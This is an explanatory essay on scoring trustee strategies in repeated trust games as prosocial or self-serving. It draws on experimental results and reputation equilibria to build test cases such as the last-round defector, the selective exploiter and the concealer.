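# Measuring prosocial and self-serving strategies in repeated trust games

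## The repeated trust game and what a scorer does

A trust game is an economic experiment in which one player, the investor, may send money to another, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three, and the trustee decides how much of the larger sum to give back. Economists use the game to measure trust (how much the investor risks) and trustworthiness (how much the trustee returns). In a repeated trust game, the same two players play several times, and each can react to what the other did earlier.

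Repetition makes trustworthiness harder to measure. A trustee may return money because they care about the investor or because a disappointed investor would stop sending, and the two kinds of trustee can look alike for several rounds. A scorer is a rule that rates a trustee's play, or the strategy behind it, on a scale from prosocial (roughly, giving weight to what the other player gets) to self-serving.

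### One round between strangers

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) introduced the most copied version of the trust game, called the investment game, in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. Each player starts with $10. The investor sends any whole number of dollars from 0 to 10, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee returns any part of the tripled sum, which ends the game. The players never learn who their partner was, and the procedure hides each person's decision even from the experimenter. Nobody can build a reputation, sign a contract or take revenge, so a trustee gains nothing later by returning money.

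If both players care only about their own money, the trustee does best to keep everything, because every dollar returned is a dollar lost, whatever the investor sent. *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies* (Jiang, Lunawat and Shapiro, 2015), which replicates the experiment, explains that this makes keeping everything a dominant strategy, the best choice against anything the other player might have done. A self-interested investor who works this out sends nothing. Both players then leave with their original $10, although sending the full amount would have raised their combined total from $20 to $40.

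*Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a summary in EconPort's online handbook of experimental economics, gives the results for 32 pairs. Thirty of the 32 investors sent something, and five sent all they had. The average amount sent was $5.16. Among the 28 trustees whose investor had sent more than a dollar, 12 returned nothing or one dollar, and about as many returned more than the investor had sent. On average, investors got back about 50 cents less than they sent. The returned share (the part of the multiplied amount that the trustee gives back) was therefore about 0.30, just under the one third at which an investor breaks even when the money triples.

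Berg and colleagues then gave 28 new pairs a summary of what the first group had done. Investors sent $5.36 on average, hardly more than before, but they now gained $1.10. The returned share was about 0.40. The rise in what trustees paid back was significant only at the 10 percent level, so this is weak evidence that seeing past play changes how trustees behave.

Later work has not changed the broad picture. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. The average amount sent in that meta-analysis was half the endowment, according to *The determinants of trust*, a study of representative samples in six OECD countries. Trustors there sent 6 units out of 10, and trustees returned 34 percent of what they had available. *Prosocial Behavior and Subjective Insecurity in Violent Contexts* gives the usual range of returns as 30 to 40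 percent of the tripled amount. With average returns of about one third, people who trust a stranger roughly break even. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, quote a survey of the field that reached the same conclusion.

These averages depend on the rules of the game. The field experiments in *Prosocial Behavior and Subjective Insecurity in Violent Contexts* produced an average return of 64 percent, about double the norm, but trustees in those experiments could also return money from their own endowment. In *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier working paper on 84 experiments, Johnson and Mislin attributed about 40 percent of the variance in trust and 30 percent of the variance in trustworthiness to differences in experimental protocol. The same returned share may therefore reflect quite different conduct in different versions of the game, which is a reason to compare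 trustees only within a single game with fixed rules.

### What repetition changes

Suppose the same two players, both purely selfish, play exactly ten rounds and know the number in advance. In round ten, the trustee would keep everything because no rounds remain, so the investor sends nothing. In round nine, the trustee knows that the investor will send nothing in round ten, whatever happens now. The trustee therefore has no reason to return money in round nine, and the investor again sends nothing. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so the investor never sends anything, just as in a one-round game.

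Real players do not follow it. In *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction*, Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2018) analysed 93 pairs who played ten rounds in which each investment was tripled. Investments averaged about half the endowment. Knowing when the game will end still affects play, however. *The Trust-Building Game* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which sending and returning both rose over the rounds, but trust then often fell suddenly near the end.

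An uncertain end changes the theory's prediction, because backward induction has to start from a known last round. *Inferring repeated-game strategies from actions* (Engle-Warnick and Slonim, 2006) compared laboratory games with a known end and an uncertain end. Each player had 40 cents per round and two choices. If the investor sent money, the trustee held 120 cents and could either keep it all or return 60. In one condition the game lasted five rounds, and in the other each round had a 0.8 probability of being followed by another.

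The threat of losing future trust can support cooperation. Suppose the investor will never send again if the trustee once returns nothing. By keeping everything, the trustee gains an extra 60 cents now but loses 20 cents in every later round, because the trustee earns 40 cents in a round without trust and 60 in a cooperative one. If the game continues with probability *p*, the expected number of later rounds is *p*/(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.75, that is three rounds, and the expected loss of 60 cents equals the gain. At 0.8, it is four rounds, so the expected loss is 80 cents and a selfish trustee does better to return the money. Engle-Warnick and Slonim chose 0.8 because it is only slightly above the threshold, which made cooperation possible but difficult. Mutual trust is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by deviating alone. It is also an equilibrium for the investor never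 to send and the trustee never to return, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between the two.

Players' behaviour differed between the conditions roughly as expected. When the end was uncertain, a single investor strategy called the grim trigger (send until the trustee first keeps everything, then never send again) reproduced every move in 72 percent of the games in one sample and 67 percent in another. When players knew there would be five rounds, the best-fitting strategies included some in which investors stop sending in round four or five and some in which trustees stop returning money in round three or four. Even so, trustees who still received money in the last round kept all of it only 44 percent of the time, so a majority of them passed up a free gain. Every session ran twenty games with an uncertain end before the twenty with a known end, so experience may explain some of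 the difference.

A threat to withdraw trust also requires an investor who knows what the trustee did. Duffy, Xie and Lee (2011), in *Social Norms, Information and Trust among Strangers*, randomly re-paired players in every period. When investors were told nothing about their trustee, trust and returns both hovered around one third, whether or not players knew when the game would end. In theory, the fear of setting off spreading distrust could have kept everyone cooperating, but it did not in these groups. When investors could see how often a trustee had returned money in the past, trust and returns both rose significantly. Showing only the trustee's latest choice had a less consistent effect. Trust and returns rose when this information was added but did not change significantly when it was removed.

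### Policies, records and scorers

A policy, or strategy, is a complete rule for what a player does after every possible history of play. Most of a policy is never observed. Even in the one-round game, a trustee's policy is a list of eleven returns, one for each amount the investor might send. With whole-dollar amounts, there are about 528 billion possible lists, and one round of play reveals only one entry in the trustee's list. In a repeated game, the policy must also cover situations such as what to do in round six after a bad round five, or when the investor stops sending and then starts again.

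A record is the part of past play that a partner or a later examiner can see. *Biosensor Approach to Psychopathology Classification* (Koshelev, Lohrenz and colleagues, 2010) describes each round of a ten-round trust game by two numbers, the fraction the investor sent and the fraction the trustee repaid, so a full record has twenty entries. A record can contain much less. In one of Duffy and colleagues' treatments, investors saw only whether the trustee had kept or returned the money in the previous period.

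A scorer assigns a number or a rank to a policy. The simplest scorer averages the returned share over all rounds in which the investor sent something. More elaborate scorers differ first in the information available to them and then in their formulas.

An examiner may have the policy's rule, for example as computer code. Suppose a trustee returns half in every round except the last, when it keeps everything. Its code contains a condition on the round number, which a careful reader can find without playing a game. Longer programs are harder to read, and a human player provides no code.

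An examiner without the code may still be free to test the policy as often as necessary, against investors the examiner designs. Any test that lasts the full ten rounds shows how the same trustee behaves. Testing cannot rule out a special response to a situation that no test has produced.

A scorer with only a record of games that others have already played is in the weakest position. Nine rounds of this trustee's record are identical to nine rounds from one that always returns half. Engle-Warnick and Slonim's experiment suggests that this problem is common. The grim trigger fitted 72 percent of investor play in their first sample, but their figures imply that the much simpler plan of sending in every round, whatever the trustee did, fitted 61 percent of the same games. In those games the trustee had given the investor little or no occasion to carry out the threat to stop sending, so we can't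 tell from the moves alone whether the investor would have done so.

### The running example

One game with fixed numbers will serve for comparing scorers. It has ten rounds, and both players know this. In each round the investor receives a fresh 10 units and may send any part of them. The experimenter triples the amount, and the trustee, who has no endowment, returns anything from nothing to the whole. If the investor sends *s* and the trustee returns *r*, then for that round

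investor's payoff = 10 − *s* + *r*

trustee's payoff = 3*s* − *r*

These are the payoffs that Hula and colleagues used, with 10 units in place of their 20.

If the investor sends all 10 and the trustee returns 15 of the resulting 30, both finish the round with 15, and the returned share is 0.5. If the investor had sent nothing, the investor would have kept 10 and the trustee would have had nothing. If the trustee had returned 10, a share of one third, the investor would have finished with the same 10 as without trusting, and the trustee would have kept the whole gain of 20.

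The investor in this game follows a fixed trigger policy. It sends 10 in round one and keeps sending 10 as long as the last return was at least 10. After any smaller return, it sends nothing for the rest of the game. For example, if a trustee returns 9 in round four, the investor is one unit worse off in that round than if it had kept its money, and the trustee receives nothing in rounds five to ten.

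This is a simplification, though the grim triggers in the laboratory suggest it has some basis in what people do. Human investors are often more forgiving. In one pair that Hula and colleagues describe, the investor answered a poor return in round three by sending nothing in round four, then resumed, and repeated the sequence in rounds six and seven. The trigger investor also ignores the approaching end of the game, sending as readily in round ten as in round two. Because its rule never varies, any difference between two games must come from the trustees. But many situations never arise, such as a small investment or an investor who tries again after getting nothing back, so a scorer that relies on this one partner cannot measure how trustees respond to them.

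A ranking of trustees has to depend on what each policy would do when returning money no longer increases the trustee's earnings or when nobody can check. Ordinary play may include few or no such situations. Counting the rounds in which trustees returned money is not enough, because a trustee that cares only about its own earnings also has good reason to satisfy this investor for nine rounds.

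## Deciding what counts as prosocial

Someone who calls a trustee prosocial may be talking about outcomes, conduct or motive. The outcome is how much money each player ends up with. Conduct is how the trustee would treat the investor in every situation that could arise, including those that a particular game never reaches. Motive is why the trustee treats the investor that way. A trustee may return money out of concern for the investor, to repay a favour, or to keep the investments coming.

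### Where the three come apart

A policy can produce good outcomes with one partner even if it would exploit another. For example, a trustee called a selective exploiter returns half until an investor forgives a loss by sending again after getting nothing back (because a payment went astray, say). From then on, it keeps everything. The trigger investor never sends again after a return below 10, so it never sets off the exploitation. Both players finish the ten rounds with 150 units, the same as when the trustee is a fair returner, which returns half in every round. Scoring only payoffs would therefore rate the two trustees equally.

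Good conduct can also lead to a bad outcome. Suppose a fair returner sends back 15 units in round one, but a computer fault loses the payment. The trigger investor receives nothing, so it sends nothing for the remaining nine rounds. It finishes with 90 units, 10 fewer than if it had never sent anything and the same as it would have had with a taker, a trustee that always keeps everything.

A trustee might return half to every investor in every round only because he wrongly believes that the experimenter will fine anyone who returns less. His conduct is faultless, but his motive is entirely selfish. Another trustee, out of kindness, wants the investor to have 15, but she misreads the instructions and thinks that returned money triples too. She sends back 5 of her 30, and the investor stops sending money and ends up with 95, less than if the investor had never sent any.

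### Separating motives by subtraction

Experimenters can learn something about motives by removing one possible reason for a choice at a time. In *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, Cox (2004) did this with three games, which he called a triadic design. He defined reciprocity as a motivation to repay a generous or helpful act with another. A trustee may also return money for reasons that do not depend on what the investor did, such as altruism or a dislike of unequal payoffs. Similarly, an investor who sends money may trust the trustee to return some of it, or may be making a gift.

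The first game was the ordinary one-round investment game, with $10 for each player. In the second, the investor made the same choice but the trustee could return nothing, which made it a dictator game, where one player decides how to divide money and the other has no say. The third game removed the investor's choice. Cox gave each pair the amounts that a pair in the first game held after the investor had sent money. If that investor had sent $5, the new pair started with $5 and $25, and the richer player could hand over up to $15. These players did not know where the amounts came from, so they had no favour to repay.

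Subtracting the averages gives

trust = sent in game 1 − sent in game 2 = 5.97 − 3.63 = $2.34

reciprocity = returned in game 1 − returned in game 3 = 4.94 − 2.06 = $2.88

Players still sent about 60 percent as much as investors when trust could not be the reason, and gave about 40 percent as much as trustees when reciprocity could not be. Trustees returned more than players gave in the third game when the investor had sent $5 or more. When the investor had sent $5 to $7, five of the nine trustees returned more than that amount, while one of the nine players with the same money in the third game gave at least that much. Among trustees who had received the full $30, five of 13 returned at least $10, compared with one of 13 players in the third game.

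In the second game, a player chooses the gift he likes best, knowing that nothing will come back. If he would send more than that in the first game, he must expect some money back, because otherwise he would regret sending the extra. The same reasoning applies to trustees. But Cox used different people in each game, about 30 pairs per game, so his subtraction compares groups and can't identify which individual trustees were reciprocating. A scorer that can run a policy any number of times can avoid this problem by putting the same policy through all three games.

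The result for investors is much firmer than the result for trustees. The amounts sent differed significantly in all three of Cox's tests (p = 0.010 each). For the amounts returned, the difference in means was significant (p = 0.018), but a rank-based test was borderline (p = 0.061) and a comparison of the whole distributions was not significant (p = 0.219). Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2017), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, recruited participants from an online job market and reproduced the finding on trust but not the one on reciprocity. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, got the same result with an online sample from the United States. However, Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2015), in *Trust and reciprocity*, found that the design does give evidence of reciprocity once the analysis accounts for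 how unequal the players are when the trustee decides.

Subtraction also assumes that people bring the same preferences to each game, which may not hold. One of Cox's referees objected that the three games might evoke different norms of fairness, and Cox left the matter to later research. Detemple (2024), in *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game*, asked participants how they saw the dictator and trust games. People perceived the same game in substantially different ways, and their perceptions also depended on the order of the games. Some of the difference that Cox attributed to reciprocity could therefore come from how people understood each game.

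### When cooperation also pays

Repeating a game gives selfish players a reason to be kind. *Who cooperates in repeated games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma to study whether generous people are the ones who cooperate. In each round, both players decided at the same time whether to pay 2 units so that the other would receive a larger benefit, which was 3, 4, 5 or 8 units depending on the session. Each round had a 7/8 probability of being followed by another, and the computer reversed one intended move in eight, so players sometimes defected by accident. With a benefit of 3, the only equilibrium is for both players always to defect, but with the larger benefits they can also sustain cooperation in equilibrium.

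Afterwards, each participant divided $6 with a stranger who would take part in a later study and would get nothing else. The stranger had not played, so the gift could not repay anyone. Forty-five percent gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

Generosity predicted cooperation only where cooperation was not an equilibrium. There, participants who gave money to the stranger cooperated more often (p = 0.045). With the larger benefits, the estimated effect was about a quarter of the size and not significant. In those sessions, participants who gave nothing were, if anything, slightly less likely to always defect (p = 0.059). Most participants' own explanations were consistent with this. With the larger benefits, 75 to 83 percent rated earning the most points in the long run above helping the other player as a reason to cooperate.

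The contrast is less secure than these figures suggest. Only 72 people, in three sessions, played the version with the smallest benefit, and a direct test of whether generosity mattered more there than elsewhere was significant only after controlling for personal characteristics such as age and gender. A single gift is also a narrow measure of prosocial motives, and it misses reciprocity. However, Dreber and colleagues also tried a utility model in which players dislike unequal payoffs, and it explained play no better than assuming that everyone wants only money. So when cooperation is profitable, frequent cooperation is poor evidence of generosity, and the same caution should apply to a trustee who returns half to the trigger investor for nine rounds.

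### Strategic and intrinsic reciprocity

In *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?*, Johnsen and Kvaløy (2014) use the trust game to study two kinds of reciprocity. Intrinsic reciprocity is a willingness to give up money to reward a kind act or punish a mean one, while instrumental, or strategic, reciprocity is giving up money now to earn more later. Their 196 participants each played a one-round trust game with four partners in turn, then played with the same four again. One group knew from the start that they would meet their partners again, while the other knew only that the experiment had a second part and learned what it was after the first part had ended.

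The table gives the share of trustees who returned more than the investor had sent, among those who received anything.

| | First meeting | Second meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Second meeting announced in advance | 73% | 34% |
| Second meeting a surprise | 53% | 62% |

The prospect of meeting again raised trustworthiness in the first meeting by 20 percentage points. In the second meeting, with that prospect gone, trustworthiness fell by more than half in the announced group and rose slightly, but not significantly, in the surprise group. Part of the gap between the groups in the second meeting probably reflects which trustees received money. Investors in the surprise group had already learned which trustees would return money without a strategic reason, and could avoid those who wouldn't.

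Johnsen and Kvaløy explain this sorting with a simple model. Suppose half of all trustees are good types, who return 15 for every 10 sent, and the other half are selfish. Sending money pays on average only if the probability that the trustee is a good type exceeds two thirds. Let σ be the probability that a selfish trustee returns money in the first meeting in order to look good. An investor who has just received money back should then believe that the trustee is a good type with probability

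0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5σ)

If selfish trustees never imitate prosocial ones (σ = 0), the probability that a trustee is prosocial after one return is 1. If they always imitate (σ = 1), it stays at 0.5 and the investor learns nothing. Selfish trustees have no reason to imitate when the second meeting is a surprise, and investors behaved as though they understood this. In the announced group, each extra unit a trustee returned in the first meeting was associated with investors sending 0.37 more units in the second. This increase was 0.12 units larger in the surprise group.

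Investors also have mixed motives. In *Discriminating strategic reciprocity and acquired trust in the repeated trust-game*, Bourgeois-Gironde and Corcos (2011) had 93 pairs play ten rounds without knowing the number in advance. The experimenters then announced five final rounds in which investors would not see what trustees returned until the experiment was over. A strategic investor should send less in these rounds, because trustees can keep the money without affecting later investments. Average investments fell only from 6.16 to 5.15 euros out of 10. They attribute the drop to strategy and the remaining investment to trust acquired during play, although investors had sent almost as much (4.85 euros) to a stranger in a single round beforehand. Investments in the hidden rounds were higher when the trustee had returned more in the open rounds, and lower when the returns had been erratic.

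### Should a scorer look at conduct alone?

The simplest argument for leaving motives out is that nobody can observe them. Cox needed three games and about 90 pairs to estimate an average motive, and the part that concerns trustees has replicated poorly. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) argue for behavioural measures in *Disentangling trust from cooperation* because an agent's internal state may not be observable in a form that anyone can interpret, whether the agent is a person or a language model. The investor's interests also favour a focus on conduct, since a return of 15 is worth the same whether the trustee sends it from kindness or from calculation.

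By contrast, conduct that depends on incentives changes when the incentives do. In the announced group, 73 percent of trustees repaid in the first meeting but only 34 percent did in the second, so an investor who judged the group by its first meeting would have expected too much repayment. Perret and colleagues model a policy designed to exploit such an expectation. Its partner checks every move until it has seen enough cooperation, then checks only occasionally. The policy cooperates until the checks become rare, then defects. If the partner checks one round in four, the policy defects undetected for an average of three rounds before being caught, provided the game lasts long enough.

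I think the objection is decisive against scoring only observed conduct, but much weaker against scoring a player's whole policy, which includes what the player would do in the last round, with a forgiving partner or when nobody is checking. Testing those situations will catch most of what makes a selfish motive worrying. Motive still matters in situations that no test covers and if the rules of the game change. For example, the trustee who fears an imaginary fine would pass every test until he learned that there was no fine.

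### Three borderline cases

**Unconditional giving.** A full returner, a trustee that always returns everything, ends the running example with nothing, while the trigger investor makes 300. This is the best possible trustee if the score is the investor's payoff, but it is less clear that anyone should want trustees to behave this way, because unconditional giving makes exploitation more profitable. In the experiment by Dreber and colleagues, when the benefit was smallest, a player who always cooperated could expect to lose 1.25 units per game against the actual mix of opponents, while one who always defected could expect to gain 3.73. Giving everything away is not self-serving, but a scorer need not rank it above an even split.

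Suppose a trustee returns 9 once, in round four, and would have returned 15 in every later round. If the trigger investor refuses to send again, it loses 30 units over the last six rounds and the trustee loses 90. Whether such severe punishment is worthwhile depends on the setting. Dreber and colleagues calculate that, with the largest benefit, a player who stopped cooperating for good after one defection would earn about 24 units per game, while one who retaliated only after two defections in a row would earn nearly 30. With the smallest benefit, the harsher player would earn 3.0 units and the more lenient one 1.5. So a scorer should not treat every refusal to cooperate as selfish.

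A trustee who punishes an investor for sending too little does so by keeping the money, which looks the same as greed in that round. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the trustee starts returning money again when the investor sends more.

People can cooperate at an outsider's expense. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had pairs of people roll dice in private. The first player reported a number, and the second player saw it before rolling and reporting their own. If the two numbers matched, each player received that number in euros. Honest pairs would match about 16.7 percent of the time. The 20 pairs in the main condition reported matches in 81.5 percent of their rounds, compared with 55 percent for people who played both roles alone. Half of the second players reported a match in all 20 rounds, which is practically impossible by chance.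 The experimenters paid out €8.56 per round, compared with the €1.16 expected from honest reports. A replication in the United Kingdom found similar levels of dishonesty.

In another condition, the second player received one euro whatever happened, so only the first player could profit from a match. Pairs still reported matches in about 41 percent of rounds, so some second players were evidently lying purely for their partner's benefit. A score based only on the partner's gains would rate these players as highly prosocial.

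In the running example, the experimenter also pays for the players' cooperation, adding 20 units whenever the investor sends 10. But the experimenter offers that money under the rules, and the players deceive nobody to get it. In games where players can harm an outsider, a scorer has to record the outsider's losses separately and should give no credit for gains that come from that harm.

### A target for the scorer

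These considerations suggest scoring a trustee's conduct across the situations it might face, with three requirements.

1. *The investor gains from trusting.* Whenever the investor sends money, the trustee returns more than the amount sent. A minimal returner, which sends back exactly 10 out of 30, fails this requirement even though the trigger investor keeps sending and total earnings are as high as with a fair returner. How much more the trustee returns is a matter of degree.
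2. *This still holds when exploitation would go unpunished.* The trustee treats the investor equally well in round ten, with an investor who would keep sending regardless, and when the investor cannot see how much money there was to share. A last-round defector, which returns half for nine rounds and then keeps everything, fails here.
3. *The record stays informative.* A partner or a later examiner can tell from the record how the trustee behaved. "Evidence-preserving" is a convenient name for such a policy, though game theorists have no established term for it.

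The third requirement is the least obvious, because an investor can gain from a trustee who leaves no record. It matters because investors can only reward good conduct they know about, as the experiment by Duffy and colleagues with visible histories suggested. If a trustee returns half in every round and then erases the log, its partner has done well, but the next investor cannot tell it apart from a taker that has also erased its log.

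## Choosing the contrast cases

Designers can test a scorer on pairs of policies whose order people have agreed on in advance, since there is no known true value of a trustee's prosociality to compare with its score. If the scorer reverses a pair, it has a fault. People have to agree on the order before running the scorer because a designer who has already seen a ranking can defend almost any result.

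A contrast case is a policy used to test a scorer. It differs from another policy in one respect, and the people judging the scorer decide in advance how the two should rank. If the scorer ranks them wrongly, the judges can tell from that one difference what the scorer fails to account for. Experimenters also include players whose behavior they know in advance. In *An experimental study of the repeated trust game with incomplete information* (Anderhub, Güth and Engelmann, 1999), for instance, the trustee could be a person or a robot that rewarded trust every time.

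Useful contrast cases are policies that a bad scorer would rate as highly as a good trustee. A taker is a poor contrast case because almost any scorer will put it below a fair returner, since the taker gives back less and the investor soon stops sending. For example, a scorer that only counts the rounds in which the investor got their money back ranks those two correctly, but it also gives full marks to a minimal returner, whose investors never gain anything.

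### Seven trustees

| Trustee | What it does | How it differs from the fair returner |
|---|---|---|
| Fair returner | Returns half in every round | |
| Full returner | Always returns everything | Amount: 30 out of 30 instead of 15 |
| Minimal returner | Returns only the amount sent | Amount: 10 out of 30 |
| Taker | Always keeps everything | Amount: nothing |
| Last-round defector | Returns half until the final round, then keeps everything | Timing: round ten |
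| Selective exploiter | Returns half until an investor has sent again after getting nothing back, then keeps everything | Partner: investors who forgive a loss |
| Concealer | Returns half when the multiplied amount is visible and less when it is hidden | Visibility: what the investor can check |

The full returner, the minimal returner and the taker differ from the fair returner only in how much they give back, so a single round can tell them apart. The last-round defector, the selective exploiter and the concealer are harder to identify because each behaves like a fair returner until some condition holds. In an ordinary game with the trigger investor and visible amounts, the selective exploiter and the concealer return 15 in all ten rounds, as a fair returner does, and the last-round defector does so in nine. Distinguishing the selective exploiter and the concealer from a fair returner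 requires a lost payment or a game with hidden amounts.

Together, these cases test all three requirements of the scorer's target. Only the concealer tests the third, that the record be informative. An investor who gets back 10 units without knowing the multiplied amount can't tell whether that is half of 20 or a third of 30.

### The order a scorer should give

A simple rule determines most of the ranking. One trustee ranks above another if it returns at least as much in every possible situation and more in at least one. For this comparison, any return above half counts as half.

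By this rule, the fair returner and the full returner should both rank above the minimal returner, the last-round defector, the selective exploiter and the concealer, and all six should rank above the taker. That fixes the order of 14 of the 21 pairs. Six of the other seven are comparisons among the four flawed trustees. For example, a minimal returner never lets the investor gain, while a last-round defector gives the investor nine good rounds and then a bad one. People can reasonably disagree about which is worse, so a scorer may rank either one higher, but its designer should be able to explain why.

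The last open pair is the full returner against the fair returner, and here the disagreement is about what "prosocial" means. Once the investor has sent 10, there are 30 units to divide whatever the trustee does, so a larger return only moves money from one player to the other. Suppose the trustee values each unit the investor receives at *w* times a unit of its own. If it returns *r*, the value to the trustee is

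(30 − *r*) + *wr*

A trustee with *w* below 1 would keep everything, and one with *w* above 1 would return everything. If prosocial means caring about the other player's money, the full returner is therefore the most prosocial trustee. An even split makes sense for someone who dislikes unequal payoffs or follows a norm of sharing. By that standard the fair returner is better, because the full returner and the taker both leave the players 30 units apart, in opposite directions.

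It is best to leave this pair out of the pass-or-fail test and report where the scorer places it. The full returner is still useful in the test set because a scorer that only penalises inequality would rate it no higher than the taker, which few people would accept.

The rule does not put the concealer below the taker, because it is based only on what the investor gets back in each situation, and the concealer never returns less than the taker. Some people may still want to put the concealer lower because an investor can guard against open greed more easily than against deception. Someone who counts deception as a wrong in itself needs an additional rule for it, and should state that rule before seeing any scores.

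### When a selfish trustee should defect

The last-round defector is the most important of the seven because it is what theory predicts of a selfish trustee. Suppose that a trustee facing the trigger investor can only return half or keep everything, and that it first keeps everything in round *t*. It earns 15 in each earlier round, 30 in round *t* and nothing afterwards:

trustee's total = 15(*t* − 1) + 30

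Waiting one more round adds 15, so the trustee earns the most by waiting until round ten. If it could return any amount, it would earn even more by returning 10 for nine rounds and then nothing, which combines the minimal returner with the last-round defector.

This calculation assumes that the investor follows a fixed rule and never thinks about the end of the game. An investor who reasons by backward induction and is certain that the trustee is selfish never sends anything. The next question is whether a selfish trustee would still imitate a fair one if investors knew it might be doing so.

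*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) answers a question of this kind for a monopolist facing a series of possible competitors. Each competitor sees what happened earlier and decides whether to enter the market. If one enters, the monopolist either fights, which costs both of them money, or gives way. The monopolist has no one left to deter after the last competitor, so by backward induction it gives way in every round and every competitor enters. Kreps and Wilson then suppose that competitors believe there is a small chance this monopolist gains from fighting. Under that assumption, even a monopolist that loses money by fighting has a reason to fight early on, to keep later competitors away.

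The same argument applies to trust. Suppose ten investors each play one round with the same trustee, and each can see all earlier rounds. An investor sends 10 or nothing, and the trustee returns half or keeps everything. The trustee is either a fair returner or a selfish player who wants the largest total for itself. The trustee knows which type it is, but the investors don't, and they assign a probability *p* to it being fair.

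The solution is a sequential equilibrium, which means that each player makes the best available choice given their beliefs, even at points the game never reaches, and forms those beliefs from earlier moves by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. We find it by starting from the last round.

With one round left, a selfish trustee will keep everything. The investor can keep 10 or send it and get back 15*p* on average, so the investor sends only if *p* is at least 2/3.

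Suppose two rounds are left and *p* is below 2/3. As in Johnsen and Kvaløy's model, what the last investor can infer from a return depends on how often selfish trustees imitate fair ones. Always imitating them cannot be an equilibrium, because the last investor would then not send, and the selfish trustee would have given up 15 for no benefit. Never imitating them cannot be one either, because the last investor would then certainly send after a return, so a selfish trustee could give up 15 now and take 30 in the next round.

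The selfish trustee must therefore return half with some probability *s* between 0 and 1. It will only leave the choice to chance if both options pay equally well, which means that the last investor must sometimes send and sometimes not. That investor must then be exactly at the threshold of 2/3 after seeing a return. By Bayes' rule,

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*) = 2/3

The bottom of the fraction is the total probability that the trustee returns half, whichever type it is. The equation makes this total 3*p*/2. The investor with two rounds left therefore expects to get back 15 × 3*p*/2, which is at least 10 if

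*p* ≥ 4/9 = (2/3)²

The possibility that a selfish trustee will protect its reputation has lowered the threshold from 0.67 to 0.44.

By the same reasoning, when *k* rounds are left, a return must raise the investors' belief to the next threshold, (2/3) to the power *k* − 1, so the total probability of a return is *p* divided by that threshold. The investor sends only if this probability is at least 2/3, so *p* must be at least (2/3) to the power *k*. At the start of ten rounds, this threshold is about 0.017, so the first investor will send money even if investors think only one trustee in 50 is fair.

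When investors' belief that the trustee is fair is already high enough for the next one to send money, a selfish trustee always returns half. The table covers the ten rounds for investors who start with a 10 percent belief. Each row assumes every earlier investor sent money and got half back.

| Round | Belief needed to send | Actual belief | Chance that the investor sends | Chance that a selfish trustee returns half |
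|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 |

From round six on, each investor sends half the time because this makes a selfish trustee indifferent between keeping 15 now and giving it up for an even chance of 30 in the next round. Once an investor declines, no later investor sends. The trustee cannot improve its record, so investors' belief about it stays the same while the threshold for sending keeps rising.

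A selfish trustee in this table may defect in any round from the fifth onward. It cooperates for longer if investors start with a more optimistic belief, and if that belief is 2/3 or more, it returns half for exactly nine rounds and keeps everything in the tenth. In that case, a selfish trustee is predicted to behave exactly like the last-round defector, even against investors who understand its incentives perfectly.

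Kreps and Wilson show that, in their game, this is essentially the only sequential equilibrium in which fighting never makes a monopolist look weaker. The equilibrium stays the same if one competitor plays every round instead of a new one each time. If the game is long, trust can begin even when the initial chance of a fair trustee is tiny. With the payoffs used here, one in a thousand is enough in an 18-round game.

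### Why early kindness is weak evidence

In the first four rounds of the table, fair and selfish trustees behave identically, so four generous returns leave the investors' belief that the trustee is fair at 10 percent. Later returns are more informative because some selfish trustees have started to defect. But for any starting belief between 1.7 and 67 percent, a trustee that has returned half nine times in a row still has a one-in-three chance of being selfish. A scorer that weights all rounds equally will therefore overrate early returns as evidence of how the trustee will behave at the end.

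Schmidt's doctoral thesis, *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models* (1994), analyses a lending game in which players believe that any move may go wrong by accident. A borrower with a good record can then still get a loan after a default. In his worked example, lenders start with a 44 percent belief that the borrower prefers to repay, and a default in the first round lowers it to about 26 percent instead of to zero. The next lender still makes a loan about three times in ten. Because a default doesn't rule out another loan, selfish borrowers intend to repay in the first round only about 93 percent of the time, so early repayment becomes weak evidence of honesty.

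### Testing the theory with lending games

In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, Camerer and Weigelt (1988) tested the theory with a lending game. A borrower played eight rounds, each with a different lender who knew what had happened in earlier rounds. Most borrowers earned more by defaulting on a loan than by repaying it. To represent the fair trustee, the experimenters gave a known share of borrowers payoffs that made repaying more profitable.

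Schmidt gives the payoffs for the sessions in which 33 percent of borrowers were of this honest type. A lender earned 40 from a repaid loan, lost 100 on a default and earned 10 without lending. A selfish borrower earned 60 by repaying, 150 by defaulting and 10 without a loan. For lending to be worthwhile in the last round, the chance of repayment had to be at least 11/14, or about 0.79. Working backwards from this threshold implies that selfish borrowers should repay for three rounds and begin to default in round four.

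Borrowers repaid early and defaulted more often as the end approached, as the theory predicts, but they repaid more often and for longer than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt suggested that lenders arrived with a "homemade prior", a belief that some of the supposedly selfish borrowers would repay anyway. If lenders expected 17 percent of them to do so, the observed behaviour would be rational. In the sessions described above, this prior raises the lenders' starting belief from 33 to 44 percent, which delays the first predicted default from round four to round five.

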